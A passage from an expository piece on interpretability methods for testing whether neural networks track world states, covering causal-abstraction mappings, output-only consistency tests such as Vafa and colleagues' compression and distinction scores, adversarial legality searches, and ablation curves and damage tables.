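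This also happens in practice. One task introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the answer is Juana. The proposed variable is the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, IIA reached 100% on language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. Linear mappings followed the real model's progress during training much more closely, although they too sometimes scored higher than the model. The flexible mapping failed when the test sentences used names absent from its training data.

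In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem and grant that the network implements all those algorithms in a minimal sense, since the mapping does give control over its answers. But they argue that a good explanation must also predict what the network will do on new inputs, and a contrived mapping is unlikely to do that. They cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict a language model's behaviour on variants of a task, such as a price comparison in a different currency.

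The reply applies well to world models because answering new queries is a form of generalisation. An experimenter can learn the mapping from the colour query alone, freeze it, and test it on landmarks and distances. A mapping that had only learned to produce colours would have no way to get the other answers right. The experimenter should also hold out some cells and fit the same kind of mapping to an untrained network.

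Restricting the mapping to linear functions isn't enough by itself. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a deliberately absurd hypothesis on the language model Pythia-1B: that a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine subject takes "are". A linear mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation made edits behave as if this were true. The mapping had joined two unrelated directions, one that separates sentences by gender and one that pushes the verb towards the plural, so copying a value along the first moved the activations along the second.

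The same thing happened with a more plausible variable, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Copying "no carry" into Llama-3.1-8B as it adds 27 and 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and the learned edit could do this. But removing the two dimensions that the mapping used reduced accuracy on ordinary sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, about as much as removing two random dimensions did. Self-repair could hide some of the damage, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, but this is strong evidence that the model doesn't normally use those dimensions to carry the 1.

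In the 2026 argument, an illusion that Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described earlier is a special case. It combines a direction that later layers ignore with one that is normally inactive. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues had replied that using ignored directions isn't a fault in itself, because a real variable may lie partly along them. The 2026 argument avoids that dispute because the objection is that the two directions are unrelated in the network's own calculation.

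Checking every answer will expose a parasite feature that pushes on a single output, but not one that pushes on the real state variable. If a mapping joined some irrelevant property of the trip to the true cell code on the ring, all the answers would change consistently, and we would be mistaken about what normally sets the variable. Sutter and colleagues' plots suggest a way to catch this mistake. For genuine subject-verb agreement in number, unedited sentences already lay in the region that produces their own verb form. For the parasite features, all the unedited inputs lay in a neutral zone between the two output regions, and only the edit moved them out.

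## Checking consistency from outputs alone

Editing activations requires access to the network's internals, which the companies behind the leading language models rarely give outsiders. An investigator who sees only inputs and outputs can still check consistency, because the current state determines what can follow, however it was reached. On the ring, four clockwise steps and eight anticlockwise steps both end in cell 4. If a network tracks the cell, it should give the same answers after both trips, whatever steps and queries come next. After a trip that ends in cell 3, at least one later answer should be different.

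### States defined by what can follow

The formal version of this idea uses a *finite automaton*, which has a finite list of states, a starting state, and a table that gives the next state for each state and token. An illegal token leads to a reject state, which the automaton can never leave. The sequences that avoid the reject state make up the automaton's *language*. Othello can be described this way, with one state for each combination of board position and player to move.

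For the ring, suppose each sequence is a list of steps, then the query "colour", then the correct answer. Cells 3 and 4 are both green, so "colour, green" is a legal continuation from either. But "one step anticlockwise, colour, red" is legal from cell 3 and illegal from cell 4.

The *Myhill–Nerode theorem*, from the late 1950s, turns this into a definition of a state. Call two histories $s_1$ and $s_2$ equivalent if every continuation $x$ is legal after both or after neither:

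$$s_1 \sim s_2 \iff \text{for every } x,\ (s_1x \in L \iff s_2x \in L),$$

where $L$ is the language. By the theorem, a finite automaton for $L$ exists exactly when the histories fall into a finite number of equivalence classes, and the smallest such automaton has one state per class. Half of the argument is short. Two histories that put an automaton in the same state have the same continuations, so there can't be more classes than states. For the other half, one can use the classes themselves as states, because adding the same token to two equivalent histories gives two equivalent histories.

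With the colour query alone, trips round the ring fall into 12 classes, one for each cell, as long as the agent can keep walking before the query comes. Without any queries, all trips would fall into one class, because every step is always legal. Tests on outputs can therefore detect only aspects of the state that affect what may follow.

### A model that ignores the board

The usual check on a network's outputs is whether its next token is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant of Connect-4 to show how weak that check can be. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and $n$ rows until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. Any column that isn't full is a legal move, so the state is just the seven column heights.

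Now take a "model" that always gives each column a probability of 1/7. It has no information about the board, and it can make an illegal move only when at least one column is full. Each height can be anything from 0 to $n$, so the fraction of states with no full column is

$$\left(\frac{n}{n+1}\right)^7,$$

which is 99.3% for $n = 1000$. The model therefore scores above 99% on next moves.

The check fails because most boards allow the same next moves, and the legal moves on two boards differ only once a column fills up on one of them. In a smaller example, Vafa and colleagues compare two boards with identical legal moves. The shortest continuation that is legal from only one of them has four moves, while about $8.8 \times 10^{27}$ continuations of 29 moves are legal from both. Vafa and colleagues also prove that a network that accepts exactly the legal tokens after every legal history has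 recovered the whole language, so a perfect next-token score would be enough, but a nearly perfect score doesn't carry the same guarantee.

### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations. Let $L(s)$ be the set of continuations that are legal after history $s$, and let $L_m(s)$ be the set that the network accepts, meaning that it gives every token in the continuation a probability above some threshold. The *boundary* $B(s_1, s_2)$ contains the continuations that are legal after $s_1$ but illegal after $s_2$ only because of their last token. Replacing $L$ with $L_m$ gives the network's boundary, $B_m(s_1, s_2)$.

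*Sequence compression* uses two histories that lead to the same state. Their true boundary is empty, so any continuation in the network's boundary $B_m$ is a mistake. The pair scores 1 if $B_m$ is empty and 0 otherwise. The *compression precision* is the average score over many pairs.

*Sequence distinction* uses histories that lead to different states, and has two scores:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap (L_m(s_1) \setminus L_m(s_2))|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_m \cap (L(s_1) \setminus L(s_2))|}{|B_m|},$$

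where $\setminus$ means "but not in". Suppose ten continuations separate two states, and the network accepts six of them after $s_1$ and rejects those six after $s_2$. Its recall is 60%. If the network's own boundary has eight continuations and six of them really separate the states, its precision is 75%.

An investigator needs both the compression test and the distinction test. The Connect-4 model that ignores the board passes every compression test because it treats all histories alike, but its distinction recall is zero. A network that treated every history as a separate state could have high distinction recall and still fail the compression test.

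Network H from the ring example would also get full marks if its separate rules were all correct, so these scores measure only whether a network behaves as if it tracked the state.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

The main application was a street network with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a taxi ride's origin and destination, then a compass direction such as "NE" for each turn, and an end-of-ride marker. A state consists of the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million states.

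Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on each of three datasets. The first had 2.9 million shortest routes between the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides. The second had 31 million routes that were shortest after the researchers added random traffic delays, and the third had 91 million random walks. They then asked each transformer for routes between new pairs of points. Between 96% and 99% of the routes were valid, and 97% of those from the network trained on shortest routes were the shortest.

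They also ran a *detour test*. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a different legal turn from which the destination could still be reached. They then counted how many routes stayed legal all the way to the destination.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Location probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, 10% random detours | Valid routes, 75% random detours |
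|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 74% |

The legal-turn scores are rounded, and no network was perfect. With detours at 1% of turns, the shortest-path network's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk network held up much better, still completing 51% of routes when detours came at 75% of turns and each detour was the legal turn it ranked lowest.

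The two existing measures, legal next turns and the location probe, barely distinguish the three networks. The new measures distinguish them clearly because they compare continuations longer than one turn. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn, the random-walk network's compression precision was 100%, but it fell to 50% when they compared full continuations.

These results have more than one possible cause, though. A shortest route never contains a detour, so the detour test gives the shortest-path networks a kind of history that they never had in training. They may lack a map, or they may have one and lose their place on it. The compression test is also very strict. The researchers sampled 30 complete continuations after one history and failed the pair if any token in any of them fell below the minimum probability after the other history. If the continuations averaged 50 turns,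 that would be 1,500 checks. A network that failed one check in 2,000 at random would then pass only

$$0.9995^{1500} \approx 47\%$$

of pairs, which is close to the random-walk network's score. Real errors probably come in clusters, but a low compression score clearly doesn't require a high error rate per turn. For the random-walk network, Beckmann and colleagues later found that a probe read the correct shared intersection after both histories, even in pairs that failed the test.

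### How the acceptance threshold affects the verdict

A transformer gives every token some probability, even an absurd one, so the investigator has to decide how much counts as acceptance. Vafa and colleagues used a threshold of 1%. A legal turn with a probability of 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after another then counts as a compression failure, although the two predictions are almost the same. Their own checks with other thresholds, on smaller samples, gave these results:

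| Threshold | Random walks: compression | Random walks: recall | Shortest paths: compression | Shortest paths: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 100% | 8% | 16% |
| 1% | 46% | 100% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 79% | 97% | 36% | 29% |
| 0.0001% | 99% | 11% | 70% | 29% |

At a very low threshold the network accepts nearly everything, so it passes the compression test for the same reason as the Connect-4 model, and its recall falls sharply. Vafa and colleagues correctly conclude that the verdict is stable, since no threshold gives any of the networks a perfect score. But the random-walk network's scores depend heavily on the threshold. At 1% it fails more than half of the compression tests, and at 0.01% it does well on both measures. The threshold matters much less for the shortest-path network, because its recall never rises above 29%.

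The investigator should therefore report the scores over a range of thresholds. The detour test is a useful supplement because it uses only the network's top prediction and so needs no threshold.

### Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues also tested two networks from the original Othello study. The one trained on random legal games, which is the network used in the editing experiments, scored 98% on compression, 99% on distinction precision and 100% on recall. The one trained on championship games scored 0%, 65% and 27% on the same measures.

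The threshold may explain part of that gap. Strong players avoid many legal moves, so a network trained to predict their games should give those moves very low probabilities. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, point out that a network can't learn to tell illegal moves from bad ones through ordinary training on expert games. The championship network's predictions might also legitimately depend on the history, since earlier moves can reveal how skilled the players are.

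Neither explanation accounts for the detour results. When random legal moves replaced 10% of each network's choices, the championship network completed only 5% of games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for the other network. This is better evidence that the championship network doesn't apply the rules reliably outside familiar games.

The third application tested language models on a seating puzzle. Three people sit in three seats, and statements such as "A is in seat 1" narrow down the arrangement. The state is the set of arrangements still possible, and a statement is legal if it leaves at least one. The researchers gave a model two different lists of statements that led to the same state, and asked after each list whether a further statement was legal.

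The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are now of historical interest. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fully determined the arrangement, but its compression precision was only 21% and its distinction recall 56%. Qwen 1.5 (110B) had the highest compression precision of the eight models, at 53%.

The scoring was again strict, because the researchers tried five further statements per state and counted a single disagreement as a failure. If a model made random mistakes in 16% of its judgements, it would disagree with itself on about 27% of statements and pass all five about 21% of the time, the same as GPT-4. The low score shows that GPT-4 was unreliable on these questions, but random mistakes could explain it even if GPT-4 didn't handle the two lists separately.

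### Searching for the worst history

Balogh and Jelasity regard the acceptance threshold as ad hoc and propose a test without one. They ask only whether a network's top prediction is always legal, and they search for a history after which it isn't. In their chess version, an adversary plays white and the network plays black. After history $s$, the adversary considers each legal move $a$ and looks up the highest probability that the network would then give to any illegal reply $b$. It plays the move for which this is largest:

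$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \text{ legal}} \ \max_{b \text{ illegal after } a} P(b \mid s, a).$$

They trained 24 networks on six sets of games with four training methods, and started 1,000 games against each from openings in its training data. The networks with the most training data chose legal moves 99.75–99.98% of the time on ordinary test games. One of them had learned by ordinary next-token prediction from ten million random games. It made an illegal move in 17% of games when white played the moves it predicted, with any illegal ones corrected, in 67% when white played random legal moves, and in 97% against the adversary.

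A network trained on 16 million human games did much better, making an illegal move in just under 40% of games against the adversary. When the games began with 60 random legal moves instead of a familiar opening, that figure rose to 86%. As with championship Othello, the network's ability to play legal moves depended partly on staying close to its training games.

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that none of the 24 networks is sound. One legal history that leads a network to produce an illegal move is enough to prove that network unsound. The result is less useful for deciding between a world model and heuristics, because a network that kept one record of the board but occasionally got a bishop's position wrong would also fail. The adversary searches for the positions where such errors occur.

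### Consistent mistakes

A network's occasional errors can be informative if the investigator checks whether they are consistent with each other. Suppose a network has learned the ring with the tower in cell 9 instead of cell 10. If it stores the location once, the mistake should affect every answer that depends on the location. It should answer that the tower is in the next cell from cell 8, and that reaching the tower from cell 6 takes three clockwise steps instead of four. If the two answers come from separate rules, one can be wrong and the other right, or each can imply a different location.

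To score consistency, the investigator works out which location each wrong answer implies and counts how often wrong answers to two kinds of query imply the same location. If the mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the 11 wrong cells, they would agree about 9% of the time.

The real baseline is usually higher because some mistakes are more likely than others. Two unrelated rules could both give Sydney as the capital of Australia because it is the country's most famous city. Other models can provide a better baseline. If they all give the same pair of wrong answers, the questions probably lead models to them. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that errors on everyday reasoning problems were remarkably consistent across language models, including seemingly odd mistakes on single questions.

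Wolfram and Schein applied the idea to OpenAI's GPT-4o in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs* (2025). The model made the same mistakes whatever the wording or language of the prompt, but substantially different prompts that relied on the same information often gave inconsistent results. Wolfram and Schein take this inconsistency as a sign that GPT-4o's responses may not come from a single universal world model.

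As in the fan-out test, rewordings and translations of one question count as a single query, so consistency has to be tested by comparing answers to different questions. GPT-4o did badly on that comparison. The pattern resembles Elhelo and colleagues' results on facts in different question formats. A model could also hold one fact and make a separate mistake in using it, so the investigator needs to run the same check as for edited facts, with the fact supplied in the prompt.

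People aren't a reliable standard of consistency either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* found that changing a single word made both people and models more or less accurate on problems that seem to call for the same world model. Inattention doesn't fully explain the people's mistakes, because their accuracy when shown the problems a second time was moderately correlated with their accuracy the first time (0.60). Either an inconsistent reasoner can have a world model that it doesn't always use, or people also rely on local patterns for such problems. Either way, inconsistency across a few questions doesn't show that a system lacks a world model.

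A consistent system is not necessarily accurate, either. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured whether models apply a concept in the same way when they produce an answer and when they judge one. In a medical setting, the more consistent models were more prone to mistakes, even after controlling for their benchmark scores. Within a single model, however, how consistently it applied a concept did not predict where it would make mistakes.

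### Current frontier models

The best recent data on consistency come from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a set of 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that need the same skill but change names, the order of clauses or details of a picture. Kelly and colleagues gave every question to 18 models six times. They compared each model's accuracy on a single try with the probability that it answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in total.

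| Model | Single try | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Much of this gap arises because even a small error rate adds up over repeated attempts. If each of 16 independent attempts had a 97.8% chance of success, all 16 would succeed only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better than that because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. Some of the gap also comes from the model answering the same question differently on different runs. Models choose their words partly at random, so this can happen whether or not they have a world model.

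Within a family, failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others, whereas a model that lacked the skill the family needs should tend to fail several. Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 right for 80.5% of families, compared with the 77.4% expected if failures on the four questions were independent. For the 12 best models, in 61–85% of the families with any failure, the model failed on only one question and answered the other three correctly on all six runs.

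The heuristics account predicts that success will depend on small details. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model overlooked a changed detail and solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. This looks like the result of a local rule. But visual perception errors, such as miscounting partly hidden objects, made up 73% of wrong answers. A model that misreads a picture will record the wrong value for the scene, and would then give the wrong answer even if its world model were perfect. Different models also tended to fail the same variant, so some variants may have been harder to see or read. Kelly and colleagues selected the questions because earlier models had failed them, so the scores don't represent everyday use.

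The exam also can't test for a shared state, because its variants describe different situations. To test for one, an investigator would ask several questions about the same situation and check whether the answers are consistent. For example, one of the exam's pictures shows coffee mugs, and the question is how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The investigator could also ask how many foreground mugs do have steam and how many there are in total. If the model overlooks a steamless mug but answers from one record of the scene, the steamless count and the total should both be one too low, and the count with steam should be right. If the counts don't add up, at least one of them came from something other than that record.

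## Removing components and plotting the fall in performance

Inconsistent answers can suggest that a network lacks a reliable record of the state, but they can't show which components are responsible. An experimenter with access to the activations can remove more and more components and measure the network's performance each time. An *ablation curve* plots that performance against the number of components removed.

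The pattern of damage across several queries is much more informative than the shape of one curve, as the comparison of networks H and M suggested. People usually expect the curve to fall gradually for a heuristic ensemble, because it loses its rules one at a time. They expect an abrupt fall for a network that relies on one state variable, because every query that depends on the variable fails once the network loses it.

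### Making the curve

The experimenter first decides what counts as one component, such as an attention head, an MLP block or a neuron. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) split each MLP block into quarters because removing a whole block did so much harm to general text prediction.

The experimenter also has to choose a value to replace each removed component's activation. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared two ways of removing the units most involved in grammar, setting their activations to zero and setting them to a mean value. In five language models the two methods caused almost the same pattern of damage, with correlations of at least 0.988. In GPT-2 the correlation was only 0.54, because that model's mean activations are often far from zero. If the two methods give different results, the experimenter should report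 both curves.

Researchers can remove components in random order or start with the most important. A random order needs many repeats. Ranking the components requires separate data from the data used to measure the fall in performance, because some components will look important by chance on the inputs used to rank them. A greedy order removes, at each step, the component whose loss lowers performance most given the earlier removals.

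The performance measure also affects the shape of the curve. Accuracy can stay flat while the probability of the right answer falls, because accuracy drops only when another answer becomes more probable. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) gives an example from a model that describes pictures. As the researchers removed neurons, a score for how well the description matched the picture fell gradually from 31 to 21. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, stayed stable over the same steps and then rose sharply as the model stopped producing meaningful output.

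Finally, the experimenter needs a control curve, made by removing the same number of randomly chosen components of the same type. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the five attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for mathematical word problems reduced performance on those problems by 41% and on arithmetic by 60%. Removing five random heads reduced performance on the word problems by 6% and had no clear effect on arithmetic.

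### Ten components in two networks

Suppose a network has ten components that each add 0.3 to a total, which is 3.0 when all are present. In a *voting network*, the ten add directly to the score of the correct colour on the ring, and other components do the same for landmarks and distances. The network gets the colour right when this score is higher than the score of every wrong colour. The highest wrong score varies between trips, so suppose it is spread evenly from 0 to 3.

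In a *state network*, the ten components write the cell code that all three lookups read. The lookups work only if the code's strength exceeds 2.0.

If $\theta$ is the level that the total has to exceed on a given trip, the share of trips that the network still handles after $k$ removals is

$$A(k) = P(\theta < 3.0 - 0.3k).$$

| Removed | Total left | Voting network: colour | State network: all queries |
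|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 2.4 | 80% | 100% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 70% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.8 | 60% | Every query fails |
| 7 | 0.9 | 30% | Every query fails |

Removing three components leaves the state network with 2.1 and doesn't change its performance, but removing a fourth leaves 1.8 and makes every query fail. The voting network declines gradually instead, as expected, but under the formula this difference comes entirely from the spread of $\theta$. The voting network would also fail suddenly if every rival colour scored 2.0, and the state network would decline gradually if its lookups needed a stronger cell code after long trips than after short ones.

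The damage to the other queries doesn't depend on these details. Removing the components that vote on colour leaves the landmark and distance answers intact, whether colour fails gradually or all at once, whereas removing the components that write the cell code causes errors on all three queries, and on the same trips.

### How redundancy and shared machinery change the shape

An ablation can miss a state variable if the network stores a spare copy of it. Suppose the state network has two copies of the cell code, each with its own ten writers, and the lookups work while either copy exceeds 2.0. Removing one copy then has no effect. If experimenters remove writers in random order, the network always works after seven removals, because one copy must have lost no more than three writers. It still works in 65% of runs after eight removals, 37% after nine and 18% after ten. Performance collapses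 suddenly in every run, but the average over runs falls smoothly, as if the network were losing many small rules. Experimenters should therefore plot single runs as well as the average.

Real networks have this kind of redundancy. *Induction heads* find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, which helps a model predict repeated text. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed the five strongest induction heads from each of several models, which destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain, depending on the model. The remaining components may also make up for a loss through the self-repair described earlier.

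Distributed coding can also produce a gradual decline in performance. If each writer supports the code for only a few cells, as in network M, removing one writer makes the network lose the code for only those cells.

Performance can also fall suddenly in a model where nobody has found a state variable. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 language models for the smallest set of neurons whose removal would destroy performance. In one model with 70 billion parameters, three were enough. Asked for the capital of France, it gave "Paris" a probability of 74% after one was removed, 46% after two, and 0.0005% after all three, by which point more than 30,000 other tokens ranked higher. The search found the same neurons whatever text the researchers used, provided it was longer than ten tokens. That suggests the model needs these neurons for its computation in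 general, rather than to represent anything about France. A network that used only heuristics would collapse in the same way if it lost something they all needed.

### Memorising networks and the order of removal

The best-known ablation curves come from image classifiers. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) shuffled the labels on some of the training pictures, so that a network could learn those pictures only by memorising them. They then set more and more units to zero, in ten random orders, and measured accuracy on the training pictures. Accuracy generally fell faster in networks that had been forced to memorise more.

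Morcos and colleagues expected performance to fall more steeply in a network that stores a separate answer for each picture than in one that learns the structure of the data. Memorising takes up more of the network's units, so removing units at random is more likely to affect ones the network needs. The usual prediction is the opposite, because storing separate answers is an extreme case of using many local rules, which is expected to produce a gentler slope.

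The same relationship appeared in 192 networks trained with different settings on ordinary, unshuffled labels. The area under the ablation curve had a correlation of 0.91 with accuracy on new pictures. However, training with *dropout*, which switches off a random fraction of units at each step, can flatten part of the curve. Networks trained this way lost little accuracy until the experimenters had removed that same fraction of units. Beyond that point, accuracy fell much faster in the memorising networks. Morcos and colleagues had predicted this, because a network can memorise despite dropout by storing just enough copies of the memorised information to withstand the fraction dropped in training.

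Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks*, confirmed the result for random removals and then reversed it by removing different things. Instead of single units, they took out the directions that account for most of a layer's activity. If $A$ is the table of a layer's activations and $\tilde{A}_k$ is its best approximation with $k$ directions, they passed on only the remainder,

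$$A - \tilde{A}_k.$$

The networks that had not memorised were the most vulnerable to targeted removal. This is probably because a network that has found structure in its data concentrates what it needs in a few strong directions. Removing units at random seldom destroys such a direction, but a targeted removal destroys it at once.

The two results are compatible, and they show that a network's fragility depends on what the experimenter removes and in what order. They are only indirect evidence about world models, since a network doesn't need to track a changing state to sort photographs.

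### Tabulating damage across queries

An average over many cases can hide almost all of the damage from removing a component. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that sorts pictures into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. When they greedily chose ten units to remove to harm one class, accuracy on that class fell by more than 40 points on average, while removing ten random units barely changed it.

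For a world model, the useful breakdown is by query. Each row of a damage table is a set of removed components, and each column is a query. For a set $S$ and a query $q$, one way to score the damage is

$$D_{Sq} = \frac{a_q(R) - a_q(S)}{a_q(\varnothing) - c_q},$$

where $a_q(S)$ is the accuracy after removing $S$, $a_q(R)$ is the accuracy after removing a random set of the same size and type, $a_q(\varnothing)$ is the intact network's accuracy, and $c_q$ is the accuracy of the best blind guess. The score is 0 if the removal does no more harm than the random one. It is 1 if the network is reduced to guessing while the random removal has no effect. Without the correction for guessing, a total loss on the landmark query would look mild, because a blind guess is right 75% of the time.

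The table should include at least one query that doesn't depend on the state. On the ring, the number of steps in the trip will do. Some invented results show why it matters:

| Removed components | Colour | Landmark | Distance | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers of a shared cell code | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Rules for colour, or a lookup for colour | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Machinery that every task needs | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

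Only the last column distinguishes the shared cell code from the general machinery. The colour row is ambiguous because even a network with a perfect world model has components that serve only one query. Kniazev and Fijalkow's Sudoku network uses a shared record of the board, but removing a last-layer neuron that serves a single cell should mainly affect that cell. Similarly, when Beckmann and colleagues removed a "compass" from the taxi network, it still made legal moves but became much worse at reaching distant destinations. Narrow damage is therefore evidence against a shared variable only if the experimenter has also removed the earlier components that could write one.

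As in the fan-out test, the experimenter should choose each set of components using one query and score its removal on all the queries, so that several separate counters aren't mistaken for one shared code. Recording which trips fail also helps. If colour and distance each fail on half of the trips, a shared fault would make them fail on mostly the same trips, while independent faults would make both fail on only a quarter of all trips.

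### Broad damage without a shared state

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, built damage tables for five language models and six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and school science questions. For each task they found the components that were among the most important in at least half of the examples. They then removed each task's set and tested the model on every task. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the fall in accuracy on task $A$ after removing the set for task $B$, their *specificity gap* is

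$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B.$$

When the components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, removing those for a different task did almost as much harm as removing the task's own, with an average gap of 0.7 percentage points. The gap was 29.4 points when the components were single neurons.

Addition and science questions share no state, so the broad damage must have another cause. In one of the models, 17 components belonged to all six sets, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Li and Subramani suggest that these blocks do general work for every task, and that one block can also hold unrelated features for different tasks. An experimenter who removed such coarse components and tested only related queries could easily mistake the broad damage for evidence of a shared state variable.

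Single neurons have the opposite problem, because typically only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for one example belonged to the task's common set. A neuron-level table therefore leaves out most of what the model used. The method of choosing components also matters. Two standard methods for ranking heads and blocks gave less similar rankings for the same task than one of those methods gave for two different tasks.

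Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed parts of the weights instead of activations. They measured how sharply the model's errors grow as its weights move in a given direction, which is the *curvature* of that direction. A direction that many texts rely on has high curvature on average. A direction that matters for only a few texts has low average curvature, even if it is essential for those few. The researchers removed the low-curvature directions from three layers of the language model OLMo-2-7B and compared its scores with the intact model's:

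| Ability | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics that relies on arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

They chose the layers by how well the edit suppressed memorised text, so the result in the last row is partly due to that choice. The gap between logic and arithmetic is more interesting. On one word problem, the edited model's reasoning matched the intact model's exactly until the final sum, 20 + 80 + 160, where it gave 220 instead of 260.

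This fits the view that language models do arithmetic with many narrow rules. But a single exact algorithm used only for arithmetic would also rarely run on ordinary text, so its weights could have low average curvature too. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the model may contain such a delicate structure. Their table separates widely used weights from narrowly used ones, which is not the same as separating a world model from heuristics.

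### Removing rules from Othello-GPT

The 2024 interim report on Othello-GPT describes neurons that respond to the patterns of discs that make a particular move legal. Removing one such neuron from layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% on average and changed the probabilities of other moves by about 0.03%. In the final layer, removing one raised the probability of its move by 15%, so the neurons there seem to make their moves less likely.

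A collection of overlapping rules should produce small, local effects. But they provide little evidence about whether the rules share a representation of the board, because these neurons work at the stage where the network chooses moves. The editing experiments had already shown that the legality of different squares depends on one representation of the board.

For each of the 60 playable squares, Singh and colleagues picked one pattern of discs that makes a move there legal and set to zero all the neurons whose rules matched it. As a control, they set the same neurons to zero in positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The move's logit fell by 1.61 in positions with the chosen pattern and by 0.72 in the control positions, so the damage was partly specific to the pattern.

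Legal-move accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points in the target positions. This is because Othello-GPT gives all legal moves roughly equal probabilities and illegal moves almost none, so a legal move can lose most of its probability and still rank above every illegal one. Singh and colleagues therefore also counted how often the move lost at least 90% of its probability. For the 48 squares on which the method worked best, this happened in 34% of target positions and 8% of control positions. They take the other 66% of target positions as a sign that their rules missed further mechanisms.

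They also found that removing all the neurons that followed simple rules, layer by layer, sharply reduced performance, but replacing each neuron's activity with the output of its rule kept accuracy high. This kind of substitution is useful alongside an ablation curve because it tests the proposed description of a component as well as its importance.

### Removing heuristics from arithmetic

To test the heuristic account of arithmetic in Llama3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues sorted the important neurons by heuristic, such as responding when the first number is even. They then removed the neurons for one heuristic at a time and tested the model on 100 sums to which that heuristic applied and 100 to which it didn't. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and for most heuristics it fell further on the sums to which the heuristic applied.

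In the other experiment, the researchers listed the heuristics that should apply to a single sum, then removed increasing numbers of the matching neurons. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of random neurons belonging to other heuristics. In a second model, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

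These results are the clearest example of the pattern expected from a heuristic ensemble. Removing one type of rule does limited damage because other rules still support the answer, but removing all the rules for one sum destroys performance on that sum. However, the researchers assigned neurons to heuristics partly by how much each neuron contributed to the correct answer on the matching sums, so some of the extra damage on those sums results from the selection method. A structured algorithm could also fail this way. On the ring, removing a neuron that fires for cells 1, 4, 7 and 10 would mainly harm performance on those four cells, even if the neuron were part of an exact remainder scheme.

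### Ranked heads in everyday reasoning

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* applied ranked removals to problems such as whether a painting that is north of Ali is still north of Ali after Ali turns around. For each problem, the researchers made one kind of variant by changing a relation that affects the answer, such as "north" to "south", and another by changing an object that doesn't, such as the painting to a mountain. They copied each attention head's activations from the variants into the original run and ranked the heads by how strongly each kind of change affected the answer.

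The researchers then set growing numbers of the top-ranked heads to zero in the language model Gemma-4-12B. They measured performance by the correlation between the model's results and people's accuracy on the same problems. This correlation fell quickly when they removed even a few of the heads most sensitive to objects. Removing the heads most sensitive to relations reduced it less than removing random heads did. They conclude that pattern matching drives the model's human-like answers, but add that their results don't rule out a world model.

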